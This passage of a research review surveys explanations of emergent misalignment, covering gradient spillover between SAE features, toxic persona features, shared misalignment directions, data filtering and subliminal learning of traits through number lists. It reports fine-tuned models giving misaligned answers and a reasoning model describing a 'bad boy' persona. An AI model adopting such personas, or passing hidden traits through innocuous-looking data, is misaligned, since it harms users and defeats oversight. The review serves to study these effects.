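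The way the researchers chose the features could also contribute. For code, they took activations from the end of a prompt for classifying the text as insecure or secure. Some of the features may therefore represent an unfavourable verdict rather than insecure code. A few very close pairs would also raise the average. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were also among the toxic ones, each would have a cosine of 1 with itself, and the average would be 0.21 even if the other 83 were at chance level.

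It is also unclear whether the toxic features represent the misaligned behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, they mainly raise the scores of swear words, but the misaligned answers don't require swearing. Examples include a wish to abolish taxes and start a cult, and a claim that women should not hold power.

### Training curves and filtered data

During fine-tuning on insecure code, Gemma 2 2B's activations on the eight questions moved towards both the insecure-code features and the toxic features, but not towards the secure-code features. The number of misaligned answers rose over the same period. Spillover would produce this result, but so would anything else that makes the model more harmful, because toxic features should be more active when a model is about to write something toxic.

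Minegishi and colleagues also used the geometry to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure examples, removed the half whose representations were most similar to the toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the rest. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly the model predicts insecure code, so lower is better:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
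|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Half removed by a language model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the same filter reduced misaligned answers from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced them to 53. Geometry-based filtering therefore picks out examples that contribute to misalignment. But a difference of two answers is too small to show that it works better than the judge, which had instructions to ignore code that was merely buggy or badly written.

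The filter may work simply by removing the insecure examples. If it removed all of them, the model would learn only from secure code, which produced 56 misaligned answers in the earlier experiment, almost exactly the 57 seen here. But the filter raised perplexity on insecure code no more than random removal did, which is surprising if most of the insecure examples were gone. The researchers do not report how many of the removed examples were insecure. A better test would apply the filter only within the insecure set, where every example has the same label.

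Minegishi and colleagues describe their analysis as primarily correlational and say they have not yet moved the features. One could push "insecure code" and "toxic" apart before fine-tuning, for example with an overlap penalty like that of Miller and colleagues. If spillover is responsible, the same training data should then cause less misalignment, provided the model still represents both features equally well.

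### Persona features

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the model adopting the kind of character that would give the training answers. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and compared how active its features were before and after the model was fine-tuned on bad advice. They chose the 1,000 features they judged most promising from those that had become more active, tested them by steering, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment.

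Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than written answers to imitate. They therefore take the result as a sign that the model already had a representation of misaligned behaviour that was easy to strengthen. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

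The persona theory and gradient spillover are compatible, since the toxic persona could be one of the neighbouring features that spillover strengthens. But under the persona theory, the feature grows because it helps the model predict the training answers, as malicious characters are more likely to write insecure code. Spillover would strengthen it because it lies near features that the training strengthens, whether or not it helps the model predict those answers.

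A control from the original experiments favours the persona theory. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) note in *Follow the Gradient* that models did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts presented the insecure code as serving a harmless educational purpose. If strengthening the "insecure code" feature automatically strengthened the toxic features near it, these models should have become misaligned too. However, the educational requests might also activate other features, which Minegishi and colleagues did not measure.

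Measuring harmless features near "insecure code" would allow a more direct comparison of the spillover and persona theories. Spillover predicts that every feature near "insecure code" grows in proportion to its cosine similarity, even if it has nothing to do with harm. The persona theory gives no reason to expect harmless features to grow in this way.

### Where the personas come from

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering with random features that had also become more active during fine-tuning had almost no effect.

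They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation, while others shared only a sarcastic or mocking tone. Because the models' training data is not public, these documents indicate the kind of text that may have produced the features rather than the actual sources.

Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 top documents for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but did not cause coherent misalignment. When the researchers reformatted documents as questions and answers, keeping the human author's content and tone, at most 4.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, and 32% were incoherent in that case. When a language model wrote new question–answer pairs based on the same documents, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3 27B's answers were misaligned after fine-tuning, and under 10% were incoherent.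 With the same training settings, pairs based on random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers.

A simple version of either theory has difficulty explaining this result. If strengthening a harmful feature were enough to make a model misaligned, training on documents that strengthen it directly should work better than training on its neighbours. The increases may have been too small to have this effect, since only eight of the features were among the 200 that grew most. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has to connect an existing persona to the role of the assistant, which training on a web page about a villain does not do.

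### One misalignment direction or several?

Another theory is that different misaligned models undergo similar internal changes. Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the directions this produced in models trained on different bad advice mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and adding such a direction could increase misalignment, while ablating it could reduce misalignment. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports a similar convergence in weight changes.

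In later work summarised by Reddy and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues argue that being harmful in general is a more stable solution than being harmful on only one subject, and achieves a lower loss. One possible reason is that a model that gives bad advice only about medicine must also learn not to give it on other subjects. This would explain why harmful behaviour spreads without assuming anything about the angle between the features for the training subject and toxicity. It also predicts that training on different datasets leads to the same direction, whereas under spillover each dataset could strengthen a different set of neighbouring features.

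Li and colleagues found that the directions converge only for some datasets:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same content written as code | 0.46 |
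| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

Ablating the direction for insecure code from the Olmo model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment, so a single direction is unlikely to account for all emergent misalignment. Some of the difference between the insecure-code and medical-advice directions comes from format, because the same medical content gave a quite different direction when written as code. Changing the format also reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

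In an unreviewed draft on Llama 3.1 8B, Hunter also found several groups of directions. The average direction for bad medical advice was about 100 degrees from the average for profanity and malice. If that is right, closeness to profanity features poorly explains misalignment from medical advice. The draft also illustrates why angles alone are a poor guide to effects. Directions for profanity and malice were 57% to 64% effective at steering models trained on bad advice, while directions from those models were only 12% to 15% effective when the roles were reversed. Cosine similarity also predicted steering side effects poorly.

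### Which questions the harm spreads to

The second bracket in the formula for a weight update implies that harm should spread most to questions that resemble the training prompts. Li and colleagues tested a version of this prediction in six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the average of the training prompts in activation space. After fine-tuning, they had a language model score how evil the answers were. In groups of up to 20 prompts, the rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

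Here the geometry of the base model predicts where a later change in behaviour will appear. The correlation is probably weaker for single prompts than for groups, because averaging removes noise and the researchers reported the layer that gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, and such prompts leave more room for a harmful answer.

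Li and colleagues take their result as evidence against personas, because a model that is only told to be evil shows no such relationship with distance. But a persona learned from medical questions might appear mainly on similar questions, while an instruction applies to every question. The contrast shows that training and prompting trigger harmful answers differently, but both could still use the same persona features.

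### Does the link exist before training?

If spillover starts the process, insecure code and harmful answers should already be linked in the original model. Reddy and colleagues looked for this link in gradients. For each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples, they calculated how training on it would change the weights of the last four layers, and compared this with the change from training on harmful answers to non-coding questions. They then measured how often the change from a random insecure example was more similar to the harmful-answer change than the change from a random secure example was, which would be 50% by chance.

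| Model | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |

In Mistral, the link appeared only after fine-tuning, which suggests that training created it. Qwen had a weak link from the beginning, and it grew only slightly. The result counts against spillover as the starting point, but not decisively, because the gradient comparison left out the early layers, where Minegishi and colleagues found the greatest similarity between features. A link through one small component could also be hard to detect in the gradient of a whole answer.

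Emergent misalignment may not involve one stable internal change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depends strongly on superficial properties of the data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

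### Owls and numbers

Researchers have proposed that overlap also explains subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the standard example, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to like owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers then preferred owls too. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the numbers lie near owl features in activation space.

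Zur and colleagues proposed a more specific version, token entanglement, which links particular animal and number tokens in the model's output. Overlap between the tokens' unembedding vectors could produce this link. Suppose the vectors for "owl" and some number have unit length and a cosine similarity of 0.1. If the teacher's preference for owls moves its activation 5 units along the "owl" vector, the number's score rises by 0.5. This multiplies the number's odds against an unaffected token by about 1.65, so the teacher writes it more often. Training the student to write that number pushes the student's activation towards the number's vector, which raises the score of "owl" through the same overlap.

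*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a "link" between a number token and an animal token can mean four things: their probabilities rise and fall together, their output vectors are similar, the animal can be read from an internal state, or that state controls the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others. Results can also be misleading because some models split a number into several tokens. In two Qwen models, an apparent reversal of the relationship disappeared when the researchers compared only numbers of the same length.

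*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports the most direct test. A student model learned from a teacher's output probabilities on noise. After training, the researchers replaced the output vector of the trait's token with vectors whose overlap with neighbouring tokens they had chosen in advance, and left the rest of the student unchanged. With no overlap, the trait did not leak. Across 27 replacement vectors, the trait's score tended to increase more when the overlap was greater (rank correlation 0.73).

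This comes close to testing whether changing the arrangement changes behaviour, but changing the output vector at the last step is bound to change the score. The more informative finding is that training had moved the student's activations towards the neighbouring tokens, so only a vector overlapping with them could pick up the trait. In the usual experiment with number sequences, token entanglement contributed to the effect but was not the main cause.

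Other work looks for the main cause in the context around the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect is noisy and depends on the tokens of the chat template, the standard text that marks whose turn it is in a conversation. The preference still appeared when the fine-tuned weights were switched on only at those tokens, but disappeared when they were switched on everywhere except there. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) proposes that the student in effect recovers the teacher's hidden instructions. Two changes that made training more like learning such instructions strengthened the effect, and produced it in Llama 3 models that otherwise showed little of it. Overlap between output vectors can't explain the dependence on the template, because those vectors are the same whatever text surrounds the numbers.
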